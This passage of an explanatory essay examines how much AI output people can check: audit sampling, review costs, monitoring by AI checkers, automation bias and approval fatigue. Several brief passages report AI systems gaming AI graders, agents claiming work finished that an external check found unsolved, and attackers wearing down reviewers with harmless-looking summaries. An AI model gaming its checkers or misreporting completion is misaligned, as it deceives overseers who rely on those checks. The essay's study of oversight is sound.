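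AI can make the audit cheaper. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a procedure in which an AI judge rates some items, people check those where a human answer would add enough information, and the test stops once the evidence is strong enough. In simulations, it cost up to 39% less than the cheaper of using only people or only AI. The office would first need to have people and the judge rate the same sample to learn how often the judge is wrong.

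### GDPval and the cost of reviewing everything

OpenAI's GDPval test gives a rough idea of how much time it takes to review every output. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts took 404 minutes on average to complete a task in the published part of the test, and that assessing a deliverable took 109 minutes. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes per task, making it 90 times as fast as the expert.

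Patwardhan and colleagues then supposed that an expert reviews each draft and redoes the task from scratch if the draft isn't good enough. They counted a draft as good enough if graders preferred it to the human's work, which happened 39% of the time. The speed-up becomes

404 / (4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404) = 1.12

If the expert keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough, the work goes 1.39 times as fast as it would without AI. With the older GPT-4o, trying the AI once made the expert slower than working alone (0.87 times as fast).

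Lijo notes that redoing the whole task is the harshest possible assumption. If failed drafts took no time to fix, the speed-up would be 404 / (4.5 + 109), or about 3.6. This figure does not depend on the quality of the drafts, so even a perfect model could not exceed it if the expert spent 109 minutes reviewing each one.

These 2025 figures are now largely outdated. If ties count as acceptable, the same formula gives a speed-up of about 1.75 for the 71% that OpenAI later reported for GPT-5.2. The limit of 3.6 is less outdated because it depends on the reviewer, but it is probably too low, since the 109-minute review time comes from graders who compared deliverables and wrote detailed justifications. Halving that time would raise the limit to almost 7.

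The calculation also assumes that the reviewer catches every bad draft, and it leaves out the cost of serious mistakes. Other experts judged that about 3% of GPT-5's losing deliverables would have been catastrophic if someone had used them.

### Choosing which outputs to check

Full review makes sense when the AI's error rate is above break-even and nobody can tell the risky outputs from the safe ones. Below break-even, it wastes time. Even when every output is reviewed, the reviewer may check only some of the claims in a long one. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, consider a reviewer who checks five randomly chosen claims in each document. A document with two false claims passes 22% of the time if it has 10 claims, and 88% of the time if it has 80.

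Checking a random sample of an AI's work catches errors only in proportion to the share checked. A clerk who reads a random tenth of the AI's letters will find about a tenth of the errors. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) uses random selection as a baseline, under which an office would have to check 95% of the AI's decisions to miss no more than 5% of its errors.

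Random sampling is much better than checking selected cases for measuring the error rate, because the sample represents all the work. American food benefit programs use both kinds of check. As Chohlas-Wood describes, state auditors measure payment errors by interviewing a random sample of households again and collecting new information. To reduce errors, experienced staff quickly check selected cases before payment. One state projected that three simple rules for choosing those cases would cut its error rate by about a quarter.

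Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, compared ways of choosing which patients' results clinicians should review. Their AI read the records of 136 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and decided where each new stage of treatment began. The researchers simulated how many patients clinicians would have to review to leave no more than 5% of all patients with an uncorrected error.

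| How reviewers choose patients | Share they have to review |
|---|---|
| At random | 81.9% |
| Lowest confidence stated by the AI | 62.2% |
| Least support from clinicians' earlier corrections | 44.6% |
| Perfect knowledge of which are wrong | 29.8% |

Earlier corrections worked well because the errors clustered in a few kinds of case. Treatment changes involving a transplant made up 8.7% of all changes but 34% of the AI's errors. Switches to a different class of drug made up 62.6% of changes but only 5.4% of errors. The study is small and covers one disease, but any office that records its corrections could try the same method.

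Flagging uncertain answers for review fails when the AI is wrong but shows no sign of doubt. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested this on questions about financial documents, with enough reviewers to check 20% of the answers. Reviewing the answers that looked least certain caught only 7% to 25% of the confident errors. A random 20% would catch about 20% of them, so this method was at best slightly better than chance and sometimes worse. Using signals from inside the model to choose answers caught 26% to 40%, but an office that buys AI as a service often can't see those signals.

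The break-even formula implies that the clerk should decide which letters to check by how much an error would matter. If the AI is wrong in 3% of cases, and errors take the same time to find and repair as before, the clerk should check letters where an error would waste ten hours and skip those where it would waste one. Using the same confidence threshold for both would be a mistake. But a rule based on stakes fails when a small error repeats. If the AI misreads a tariff and overpays 5,000 households by $8 each, every refund is too small to trigger a review, and the office loses $40,000 in total.

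In a method by Gibbs and colleagues, an auditor checks every decision below a confidence threshold and a random few above it. The threshold rises when those spot checks find errors. Over time, this keeps the share of errors that escape review near a chosen target, even if the AI's confidence scores are poor. But the guarantee is weak when errors are rare. If the auditor spot-checks 2% of confident decisions and the AI makes 100 errors, the share that escapes could be 50 percentage points or more off target and still satisfy the guarantee. The method also assumes that the auditor is always right.

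Even so, almost any system of selective review should include some random checks, because only they can reveal errors nobody thought to flag. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recommends them partly because a firm that audits only suspicious work can't tell whether the work as a whole is getting better or worse.

### Making errors easier to find

In Lijo's model, making errors easier to find reduces both the best checking time and the share of letters still wrong after checking, while making the AI more accurate reduces only the checking time. Suppose each contract letter links every figure to the page it came from, and this cuts the average time to find an error from 5 minutes to 2. If 10% of drafts contain an error, the best checking time falls from 12.3 minutes to 6.8, and the share of letters still wrong after checking falls from 0.85% to 0.34%.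 To save the same time through accuracy alone, the AI would have to cut its error rate from 10% to 3.3%, and the share of wrong letters would stay at 0.85%.

*The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) calculates how much of an AI's output a person would have to check to leave no more than 1% of the items wrong. It covers four AI models, used in three ways, on six kinds of document work from financial services, such as extracting the terms of a fund or reconciling accounts.

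| How the AI works | Accuracy | Share to review |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 96.2% | 100% |
| Cites its sources and states its confidence | 94.8% | 49% |
| The same, then checks its own answers | 94.8% | 44% |

The AI that only gave answers was slightly more accurate than the one that also gave sources and confidence levels, but only the second let a reviewer skip half the checking. Ahuja set the confidence threshold on one half of the cases and tested it on the other, as a real office would have to. The threshold kept errors within the limit in 17 of 20 combinations of model and task, and in 16 of 20 when the AI also checked itself. That difference of one combination is too small to support Ahuja's conclusion that self-checking breaks the limit.

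Accuracy still matters. Of the 72 combinations of task, model and way of working, 57 gave a fully correct answer in a single demonstration. Only 32 met a stricter standard, which required at least 99% accuracy, the same answer on repeated runs, genuine citations and informative confidence levels. Of the 25 that passed only the demonstration, 22 were not accurate enough, and the other three failed on other requirements.

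The AI's stated confidence was least useful on real documents. When it summarised company filings, about 96% of its claims were correct, but its confidence was barely better than chance at separating right claims from wrong ones, so a reviewer would have had to check every claim to find the wrong 4%. The citations were more helpful, since about 93% of the quoted passages appeared in the filing. A program can find the missing 7% in seconds, but someone still has to judge whether the rest support the claims.

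## What happens when AI output outgrows the time people have to check it

A check can be worth doing and still not happen because nobody has time for it. A clerk who works 480 minutes a day and spends 10 minutes on each item can check 48 items. If the electricity office's AI produces 500 items a day, the clerk can either check about 10% of them or give each one less than a minute.

Checking all 500 of the AI's replies properly would take more than ten clerks. At $20 an hour, their time would cost about $1,670 a day, while the replies cost $250 at $0.50 each.

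With a single clerk, skimming everything may catch more errors than reading a few items carefully. If errors take 5 minutes to find on average, as in Lijo's example, a clerk who reads 48 items for 10 minutes each finds about 8% of the day's errors. Skimming all 500 items finds about 17%, because the first minute spent on an item is the most likely to reveal an error. Most errors reach customers either way, and skimming loses its advantage if the clerk needs just over half a minute to open each item and see what it is about.

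A more accurate AI doesn't necessarily reduce the number of errors that get past review. Suppose an AI writes 48 letters a day and gets 5% of them wrong. A clerk reads them all and misses about one error every three days. Output then grows to 500 letters a day and the error rate falls to 0.5%. The AI still makes two or three errors a day, but nearly all of them now go out because the clerk can still read only 48 letters. Each customer is slightly less likely to get a wrong letter than before (0.5% compared with 0.7%), but the office has seven times as many wrong letters to deal with.

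### Why firms might release unchecked work

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply the same problem to a whole economy. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work.) They argue that as AI makes work cheap to produce, people's capacity to check it becomes the main limit on growth. Their core model has two costs for each task i:

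cost to automate = i / K

cost to check = w × t(i) / S

Tasks are numbered from 0 to 1 in order of difficulty for AI, and K stands for computing power combined with accumulated knowledge. In the second formula, w is the checker's wage, S is the checker's experience, and t(i) is how long it takes to learn whether a result is good. That can be milliseconds for a programming error that a compiler catches, or years for a bad investment that looks sound.

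A firm uses AI for a task if automating the task costs less than a person's wage. The firm can afford to check the result if checking costs less than it has budgeted. These two conditions divide work into four zones. The examples in the table are invented.

| | Checking is affordable | Checking costs too much |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is cheaper** | Safe industrial zone: calculating a refund | Runaway risk zone: advising a factory on a ten-year supply contract |
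| **A person is cheaper** | Human artisan zone: replacing a meter | Pure tacit zone: deciding whether to enter a new market |

Catalini and colleagues define the "measurability gap" as the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. The gap is only a rough guide to danger. If AI can cheaply do half of all tasks and people can afford to check only the other half, the gap is zero, even though nobody can afford to check any of the AI's work. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and say the risk comes from the tasks in the runaway risk zone.

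They write the harm from unchecked work as

harm = (1 − τ) × (1 − s) × L

Here L is the amount of work AI does, and s is the share of it that people have time to check. τ (tau) is how well the AI's work matches what people want, on a scale from 0 to 1.

A firm may release unchecked work because it doesn't pay for all of this harm. Suppose that checking a contract letter costs the electricity office $5 and prevents $20 of losses on average. If the office bears all the losses, checking leaves it $15 better off. If customers bear 90% of the losses, the office would spend $5 to save itself $2, so it would send the letter unchecked. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi describe the same conflict between a worker and an employer, but here it is between a firm and everyone else.

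Competition can make this worse. If buyers can't tell checked work from unchecked work, a firm that checks has higher costs and can't charge more. Catalini and colleagues add that a firm's checking also produces tools and knowledge that its rivals can use without paying.

More hopefully, their formula for the firm's choice also implies that a firm that bears at least some of the harm spends more on checking as its output grows, because it has more to lose. Rising volume alone therefore doesn't make firms cut back on checking, but they do cut back when AI improves or when somebody else bears the harm from mistakes.

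### What the model derives and what it assumes

Some of these conclusions follow directly from the formulas. As K grows, AI becomes the cheaper option for every task, while the share of work that people can check stays limited by what they can afford. It also follows that firms check too little when others bear the losses, which is the same reasoning economists apply to pollution. Catalini and colleagues describe their treatment of this last point as a sketch.

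The claim that the gap will keep widening rests mostly on the model's assumption that progress in computing lowers the cost of automating a task but not the cost of a human check. Better tools can shorten t(i), and Catalini and colleagues recommend investing in them, but the core model doesn't include tools that improve along with AI. In practice, they may well do so. For example, an AI that links every figure in a letter to its source page makes the clerk's check faster, and a better AI will usually make better links.

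Catalini and colleagues' definition of human checking also partly explains why it remains slow and expensive. They count any check that a machine can perform, such as running an automated test, as execution, so human checking consists only of what machines can't yet do.

The formula for checking costs is also odd. If two results take equally long to read, but one proves right or wrong after a day and the other after a year, the formula makes the second 365 times as costly to check. Catalini and colleagues justify this by counting the whole period during which the checker could be held responsible. But that is the cost of bearing a risk, which an insurer can spread over thousands of contracts, while reading time can't be spread that way.

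Experience can lower or raise the cost of checking. In the core model, experienced people check more cheaply, so losing them raises costs. In an extension, Catalini and colleagues let wages rise faster than experience. If twice the experience halves the checking time but multiplies the wage by 2.8, each check costs about 40% more. The effect of an expert shortage on checking costs then depends on how experts' wages respond, which the model does not determine.

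The formula for s depends on the cost of checking each task, not on how many items arrive, so it doesn't account for the clerk's limit of 48 items a day. Catalini and colleagues discuss the shortage of checkers' time in the text instead, and expect firms to respond by checking samples.

The most serious objection is that unchecked work can still be correct. In the model's production formula, AI work adds to output only if people can check it. But if 99 of 100 unread replies are right, 99 customers have received a useful answer, and when the error rate is below break-even, reading the replies would waste the office's time. Another objection is that only human effort can raise τ in the core model, whereas AI developers have reduced error rates by building better AI systems. If output grows tenfold while 1 − τ falls to a tenth of its value, total harm stays the same.

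The model is therefore a weak basis for predicting how fast unchecked harm will grow, but it does show where to look for that harm, which is in work that AI produces cheaply and whose faults take a long time to appear and harm someone else. An electricity supplier's advice on a ten-year contract fits that description much better than its refund calculations do.

### Agent hours and human attention at Anthropic

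Anthropic is an early example of an organisation where AI does more hours of work than people. Nathan Wilmers, Regina Catipon, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory studied its workforce in *How Employment is Changing at Anthropic* (October 2026), using company records, staff surveys and 17 interviews. According to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, Massenkoff and McCrory are economists at Anthropic, Wilmers is a professor at MIT, and Catipon works at the software company Atlassian. Anthropic sells the AI being studied and was preparing to offer shares to the public, so it had an interest in showing that AI agents do a lot of work.

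Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that agents' working hours passed employees' in March 2026. By August, agents directed by employees were working about six hours for every human hour, and 19 in research departments. The March total also included agents that worked autonomously, as Business Today notes, so the two figures can't be used to calculate a growth rate. An agent's hour also isn't equivalent to a person's, because agents usually work faster and may spend part of the hour on work nobody needs.

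In interactive sessions, Claude waited for human input about 80% of the time, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older*. If Claude worked instantly but people took just as long to respond, these sessions would finish only 1.25 times as fast. Halving the waiting time instead would make them 1.67 times as fast.

That supports the study's description of human attention as a bottleneck, but some of the waiting is harmless. A session can stay open while its user eats lunch or works with another agent. An engineer quoted by NDTV described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention". Someone with that many agents has to keep most of them waiting most of the time, even when working without a break.

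Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long it would take employees to read everything that Claude produced in their interactive sessions. Financial Express gives these figures:

| Department | Hours of reading a week |
|---|---|
| Engineering and research | 424 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Sales and related work | 35 |

An engineer who spent a full 40-hour week reading would get through about 9% of the output, almost exactly the share the clerk can check. The figures for other departments are less certain. Infobae's *Anthropic redujo a la mitad la contratación de empleados jóvenes* (2026) puts the reading time for non-technical staff at more than half a working day a week, far below 35 hours.

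Nobody needs to read all of the agent's output. An agent working on a program writes notes, tries things that fail and reports on its progress, but the engineer may need only the final change. The 424 hours are therefore best understood as an upper limit on reading time. With that much output, an engineer who wants to know how the agent reached its result has to choose which parts to read.

Employees are spending more effort on managing agents. Setting up and supervising AI, which the study calls "meta-work", grew from 10% to 22% of interactive sessions. These figures count sessions and include a lot of setup, so they don't measure how much working time staff spend checking. In an April survey that Infobae describes, 20% of employees said their work had shifted from doing tasks to "managing Claudes".

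Time in meetings also rose by 20% for the median employee. Anthropic attributed this to people needing to coordinate in person and confirm decisions that one person used to make alone. If that explanation is right, some of the time AI saves goes into a kind of checking that the usage records don't capture.

Estimates of AI's benefits can leave out the time people spend checking its output. In November 2025, Anthropic estimated from 100,000 conversations that AI cut task times by 80%, on tasks that would take a person 84 minutes on average. The estimate didn't count any time people spent checking the result outside the conversation. Half an hour of checking would reduce the saving on an 84-minute task to 44%.

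The shortage of attention for checking AI output probably matters most on complex work. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the largest productivity gains on this work, which also most needs human oversight. But Anthropic is unusual because its staff build AI and use it heavily, and Wilmers and colleagues caution that other firms could not copy many of its practices.

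### Code review

When a programmer changes a shared program, a colleague usually reads the changed lines, asks for corrections and then approves them, a process called code review. Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that reviewers in large organisations were short of time even before AI agents began to propose changes.

Coding agents have added a lot of code changes. According to Anthropic, the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, has more than doubled since late 2025. At Anthropic, commits (saved sets of changes) per engineer rose 5.1-fold between December 2025 and May 2026. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its programs that May.

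Suppose a team of ten engineers makes 40 changes a week and reviews each for 30 minutes. Review takes 20 hours, or 5% of the team's working time. If the number of changes grows 5.1-fold, reviewing each for 30 minutes takes 102 hours, about a quarter of the team's time. If the team still spends only 20 hours on review, each change gets just under 6 minutes. The real effect could be smaller, because commits vary in size and agents may save their work more often.

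Some of the extra code comes from people who aren't programmers. At Anthropic, coding sessions among non-technical employees rose from 2 a month in August 2025 to 90 in May 2026. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley spent eight months observing a technology company with about 200 employees. Transformer's *AI power users can't stop grinding* reports that engineers there ended up cleaning up code that colleagues in other roles had made with AI. In such cases, the person who saves time by using AI and the person who has to check the result work in different departments, so neither sees all the time and effort involved.

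Wilmers and colleagues checked whether quality had suffered by comparing how often AI-written and human-written code was later deleted, removed to fix a bug or reversed. They found no significant difference, which is evidence that producing more code need not make it worse. But if each engineer makes 5.1 times as many changes and the share that are faulty stays the same, the number of faulty changes also grows 5.1-fold.

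These measures also count only faults that somebody noticed. Catalini and colleagues give the example of code that passes every test but depends on an insecure component deep in the system. Nobody reverses that change until someone discovers the weakness. A team that reviews less carefully may find fewer faults, which would make its code look better on these measures. None of the three measures includes how long anyone spent reading the code.

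More reading time would help only if the reviewer had the right information. Jarmak describes a reviewer with a short, tidy change that has passed all its tests. The reviewer may still not know whether the agent would produce the same result again, whether the tests covered the behaviour that matters, or which of the agent's decisions were riskiest. If the agent recorded its main decisions and the evidence for them, the reviewer could spend 6 minutes on the parts most likely to be wrong.

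### AI that checks AI

If human attention is scarce, the office could have a second AI check all 500 items. This would cost little, and the cost would fall with the price of computing. Catalini and colleagues consider this option but assume that an AI checker makes many of the same mistakes as the AI it checks. Whenever AI does the checking, they multiply the rate at which AI work drifts from what people want by a penalty "much greater than 1".

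They don't measure that penalty, and it may be too pessimistic. The table uses invented numbers to show the effect of shared mistakes. The first AI makes 25 errors in 500 items, and each checker catches 90% of the errors it can recognise. In the last column, 30% of the errors are ones that no checker can recognise. In both columns, the checkers otherwise miss errors independently.

| AI checkers | Errors left, no shared blind spots | Errors left, 30% shared |
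|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 |
| One | 2.5 | 9.3 |
| Two | 0.3 | 7.7 |
| Three | 0.03 | 7.5 |

Even with shared blind spots, the first AI checker removes 63% of the errors, far more than the clerk could find by skimming. More checkers of the same kind would catch almost nothing further, because they all miss the same 7.5 errors. The clerk should therefore use a different kind of check, such as phoning customers, instead of paying for a third AI.

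A checker that only flags possible errors can't add new ones to the letters, but it can do harm by creating false confidence. An office that assumes errors are independent would expect two checkers to leave one wrong item every four days, but they actually leave almost eight a day. If the office then stops its human audits, it also loses its way of discovering the extra errors.

Checking with a model from another developer should help, but probably not enough, since groups of people corrected more of Claude Sonnet 4.6's errors than Gemini did on most datasets. An AI checker may also approve work too easily. Mowshowitz says GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what AI graders rate highly, and developers who train a model against an AI checker may teach it to write convincing errors.

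Agreement between AI checkers is weak evidence that they are right. As Jarmak notes, two graders that approve everything agree 100% of the time and never find a fault. If two graders each approve 90 of 100 items and agree on 90, that is only 8 more than the 82 expected if each had approved 90% at random.

A better test is to give the checker items whose faults people already know. A random sample is inefficient when faults are rare. If 2% of items are faulty, a sample of 100 contains about two faulty items, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Jarmak's example uses 40 routine items, 40 borderline ones and 40 faulty ones, and weights the results to match the real mix. This gives a much better estimate of how many faults the checker catches, but only for the kinds of fault that people have already found.

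### Tests and proofs as cheap checks

Automated tests avoid some of these problems because they compare the result with a fixed answer, so a persuasive explanation can't affect the outcome. They can also catch an agent that wrongly treats its work as finished. Jarmak describes 1,750 runs covering 50 tasks and four models. One model submitted work in each of its runs but solved only 44% of its tasks, according to an external check.

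Tests also keep checking time from growing in step with output. Suppose it takes 40 hours to write and review a good set of tests for the office's refund calculations. The clerk could check 240 items by hand in that time, and the AI produces that many in about half a day. Once the tests are written and reviewed, testing another thousand refunds takes almost no human time, so the assumption that checking can't get much faster is wrong for this kind of work.

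A test can repeat its author's misunderstanding of the task. An AI that has the wrong start date for a new tariff, such as January instead of March, may write a program with that mistake and a test that confirms it. A person who knows the tariff has to write the expected answers, or at least read them. Jarmak also notes that in large organisations, the full test suite can be too slow to run on every change. Even a thorough test is no evidence about the current program if the agent has since changed the code, so each result needs to record the version tested.

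A formal proof is an argument written so precisely that a program can check every step. A proof about software can establish that a program follows a written specification for every input the specification covers, whereas a test tries only selected inputs. The checking program follows fixed logical rules, so it doesn't share a language model's blind spots. Catalini and colleagues count mathematical proofs as "easy verification" because people can trust the result without understanding how the AI found it.

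With software, somebody still has to check that the specification describes what the organisation wants. A proof could guarantee that the refund program never pays customers more than they have paid in. The program could still refund customers who are owed nothing, unless the specification also included the rules on who is entitled to a refund. But the office would have to review those rules only when they changed, instead of 500 results every day.

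Much of the office's work has no such specification. Nobody can write a complete rule for whether a reply gave a worried customer the wrong impression, or whether a ten-year contract was good advice. An AI checker can catch some mistakes in this work, and people can read a sample. If too many errors would still escape, the office can produce less. Catalini and colleagues turn their formula for harm into a limit on output:

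largest acceptable output = acceptable harm / ((1 − τ) × (1 − s))

Suppose the office can tolerate 5 wrong items a day and treats 1 − τ as the AI's error rate. If the AI gets 5% of items wrong and reliable checks cover 60% of the work, the office should produce at most 250 items a day. Extending the checks to 90% of the work would raise the limit to 1,000. Cutting the error rate to 1% instead, with coverage still at 60%, would raise it to 1,250. The formula requires the error rate in the unchecked work, so the clerk still has to spend some of the 480 minutes auditing a random sample of that work.

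## Why people get worse at checking as AI gets better

Even a clerk with plenty of time can miss errors in an AI's work, and a better AI can make this more likely. As errors become rarer, the clerk gets used to finding none and may check less carefully. The clerk also does less of the work by hand and may lose the skill to recognise mistakes. If AI takes over the simpler work that clerks learn from, the office may eventually run short of people who can check the AI's work. The evidence is strongest for lapses of attention, mixed for loss of skill, and still limited for a shortage of future reviewers.

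### Rare errors

If the electricity office's AI makes one error in every 1,000 letters, a clerk who checks 50 letters a day will come across an error about once every 20 working days. In more than a third of 20-day periods, there will be no error to find (0.999^1000 ≈ 37%).

People are bad at watching for something that hardly ever happens. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for two hours and report the occasional jump of twice the usual distance. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour. Rarity also causes misses by itself. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools among pictures of other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

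Part of the explanation is that people change how suspicious something has to look before they call it an error. Some correct letters look odd and some wrong ones look normal, so the clerk needs a threshold. According to signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for such decisions, the clerk should send a letter back if

likelihood ratio > (correct letters / wrong letters) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed error)

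The likelihood ratio is how many times more common letters like this one are among wrong letters than among correct ones. As errors become rarer, the right-hand side grows, and the clerk needs stronger evidence. The table uses invented numbers, based on the assumptions that letters' oddness follows a bell curve, that wrong letters are on average two standard deviations odder than correct ones, and that a missed error is ten times as bad as a false alarm.

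| Letters with an error | Errors caught | Correct letters sent back | Errors missed per 1,000 letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 85% | 17% | 14.6 |
| 1 in 100 | 44% | 1.6% | 5.6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 0.05% | 0.9 |

The clerk is equally perceptive and careful in every row, and weighs the costs correctly, but catches 85% of errors in the first row and only 10% in the last. Customers are still better off with the better AI, because fewer wrong letters reach them. But the AI's error rate fell 100-fold, while the number of missed errors fell only 16-fold.

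The result depends heavily on how harmful a missed error is compared with a false alarm. If it is 1,000 times as harmful, the best threshold catches 84% of errors even when only 1 letter in 1,000 is wrong. An office where missed errors are this harmful should therefore tell its clerks so, and not blame them for false alarms.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) says it produces two kinds of mistake. The clerk makes an error of commission by approving a refund that the AI proposes even though the meter reading contradicts it, and an error of omission by overlooking a wrong address because the AI didn't flag it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) says that Parasuraman and Manzey explained automation bias in 2010 as a problem of how people divide their attention. Paying less attention to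 a reliable machine is partly sensible, since the clerk has other things to do.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
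|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, tested 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician. The doctors who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 percentage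 points after adjustment.

The AI was wrong in only half of the cases, so the average loss on those cases was probably about 28 points. The comparison group had correct AI advice rather than no AI, so that figure combines two effects: some doctors were misled by the wrong advice, and others missed the help that correct advice would have given. The trial is good evidence that a short course doesn't fully protect doctors from an AI's mistakes. But an AI that was wrong half the time should have made the doctors more suspicious than a good system would. Neither this trial nor the mammogram experiment varied how often the AI was wrong, so they don't show that automation bias grows as AI improves.

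Other studies found less automation bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether the percentage of tumour cells in a sample was above 25%. Wrong AI advice turned a right answer into a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, and time pressure didn't change that rate. Correct advice fixed only 29 wrong answers, so on this measure the experts would have done slightly better without the AI. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four that didn't find it tested experts on tasks from their own field, while five of the nine that did used paid online participants who had little reason to check carefully. Automation bias affects professionals too, but a drop from 80% to 20% is probably not typical of their everyday work.

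Sources that seem to support an AI's wrong answer can also make people more likely to accept it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer questions alone, then showed them an AI's answers with sources and let them revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 cases the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, and physicians kept their right answer in 31 of them. But they gave it up in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought a cited source supported the AI's answer, compared with 2 of the 25 where they saw no such support.

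Citations make errors easier to find, but these results suggest they can also make errors more convincing. The evidence is only a correlation, and physicians who were already unsure may have been more likely to see support in a source.

### When approval becomes a habit

When an AI agent asks permission for every step, people can stop paying attention to what they are approving. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes this as "approval fatigue". A typical session with Anthropic's coding agent contains about 40 actions. A clerk who has approved 39 harmless requests may approve the fortieth just as quickly, even if it would delete a customer's account.

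The companies that make agents acknowledge the problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity, in responses to a US government consultation, both described approval fatigue as a core weakness. Google DeepMind expects attackers to exploit it, for example by wearing reviewers down with requests or showing them harmless-looking summaries. These are informed opinions rather than experimental findings, and the companies have a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions.

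A high approval rate doesn't prove that approval has become a habit. If 99% of an agent's requests are fine, an attentive clerk will approve 99% of them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complex. Another warning sign is that reviewers no longer ask for more information when the stakes rise. But shorter reviews can also mean that the clerk has become better at the job.

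The obvious remedy is to ask for approval only for actions that matter. Microsoft argued in the same consultation that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person. Anthropic found that 0.8% of agents' actions on its API appeared irreversible. If the same share applied to sessions of 40 actions, a person who approved only irreversible actions would see about one request every three sessions. Some of Amazon's agents can also hand control back to the person, who then has to change details or add context, which is harder to do without thinking than approving a request.

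This remedy makes clerks less likely to approve requests out of habit, but the errors they need to catch are still rare. If the office's agent gets 1 refund in 1,000 wrong, a clerk who approves only refunds will still see one error in 1,000 requests. The office also has to decide in advance which actions matter enough to need approval, and nobody would think to require it for reading a tariff, which the agent can also get wrong.

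### Keeping reviewers alert

Planting errors can make them less rare for reviewers. Airport security systems have long inserted fake images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. Mitchell and colleagues recommend the same approach for AI agents, with a break, a change of task or retraining for reviewers who miss errors.

If the electricity office plants one error a day, the clerk will see about one error in every 50 letters instead of one in 1,000. Under the assumptions in the earlier table, a clerk using the best threshold would catch 59% of errors instead of 10%, as long as they take planted and real errors equally seriously. They would also send back about two correct letters a day, instead of one every two months. These figures are calculated, so the office would have to test them on its own staff.

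The office can also use planted errors to measure how well the clerk is checking, because real errors are too rare for this. If the clerk catches 12 of 20 planted errors in a month, the true catch rate could be from 36% to 81%, so the office should combine several months. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, and somebody must remove them before the letters go out. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could misuse the results to judge performance.

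Another remedy is for people to record their own judgement before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduces over-reliance. However, the physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues did this and still gave up right answers when a source seemed to support the AI. A trial of 70 clinicians compared AI first opinions with AI second opinions, and found no visible benefit from judging first. Judging first also requires the person to do the task, which may be practical for a yes-or-no decision on a refund but makes little sense for a 40-page report.

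There is better evidence for warnings about particular answers. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, published in June 2026, reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians were given six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on ratings by three AI models from different developers. Those physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

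This result is useful, but the researchers planted the errors themselves. Three other models may recognise a planted error more easily than an error that AI models tend to share. A green light on a shared error could make the physician even less likely to catch it.

### Losing the skill to check

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about industrial plants and aircraft, is the classic account of how automation affects skill. Designers automate whatever they can, then leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But operators who rarely do the work by hand get worse at it, and they are most likely to have to take over in unusual situations that demand more skill than normal. Bainbridge also noted that operators at the time had learned their skills by doing the work manually, and that their successors would not have that experience. The essay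 explains why skill might decline but doesn't measure the decline.

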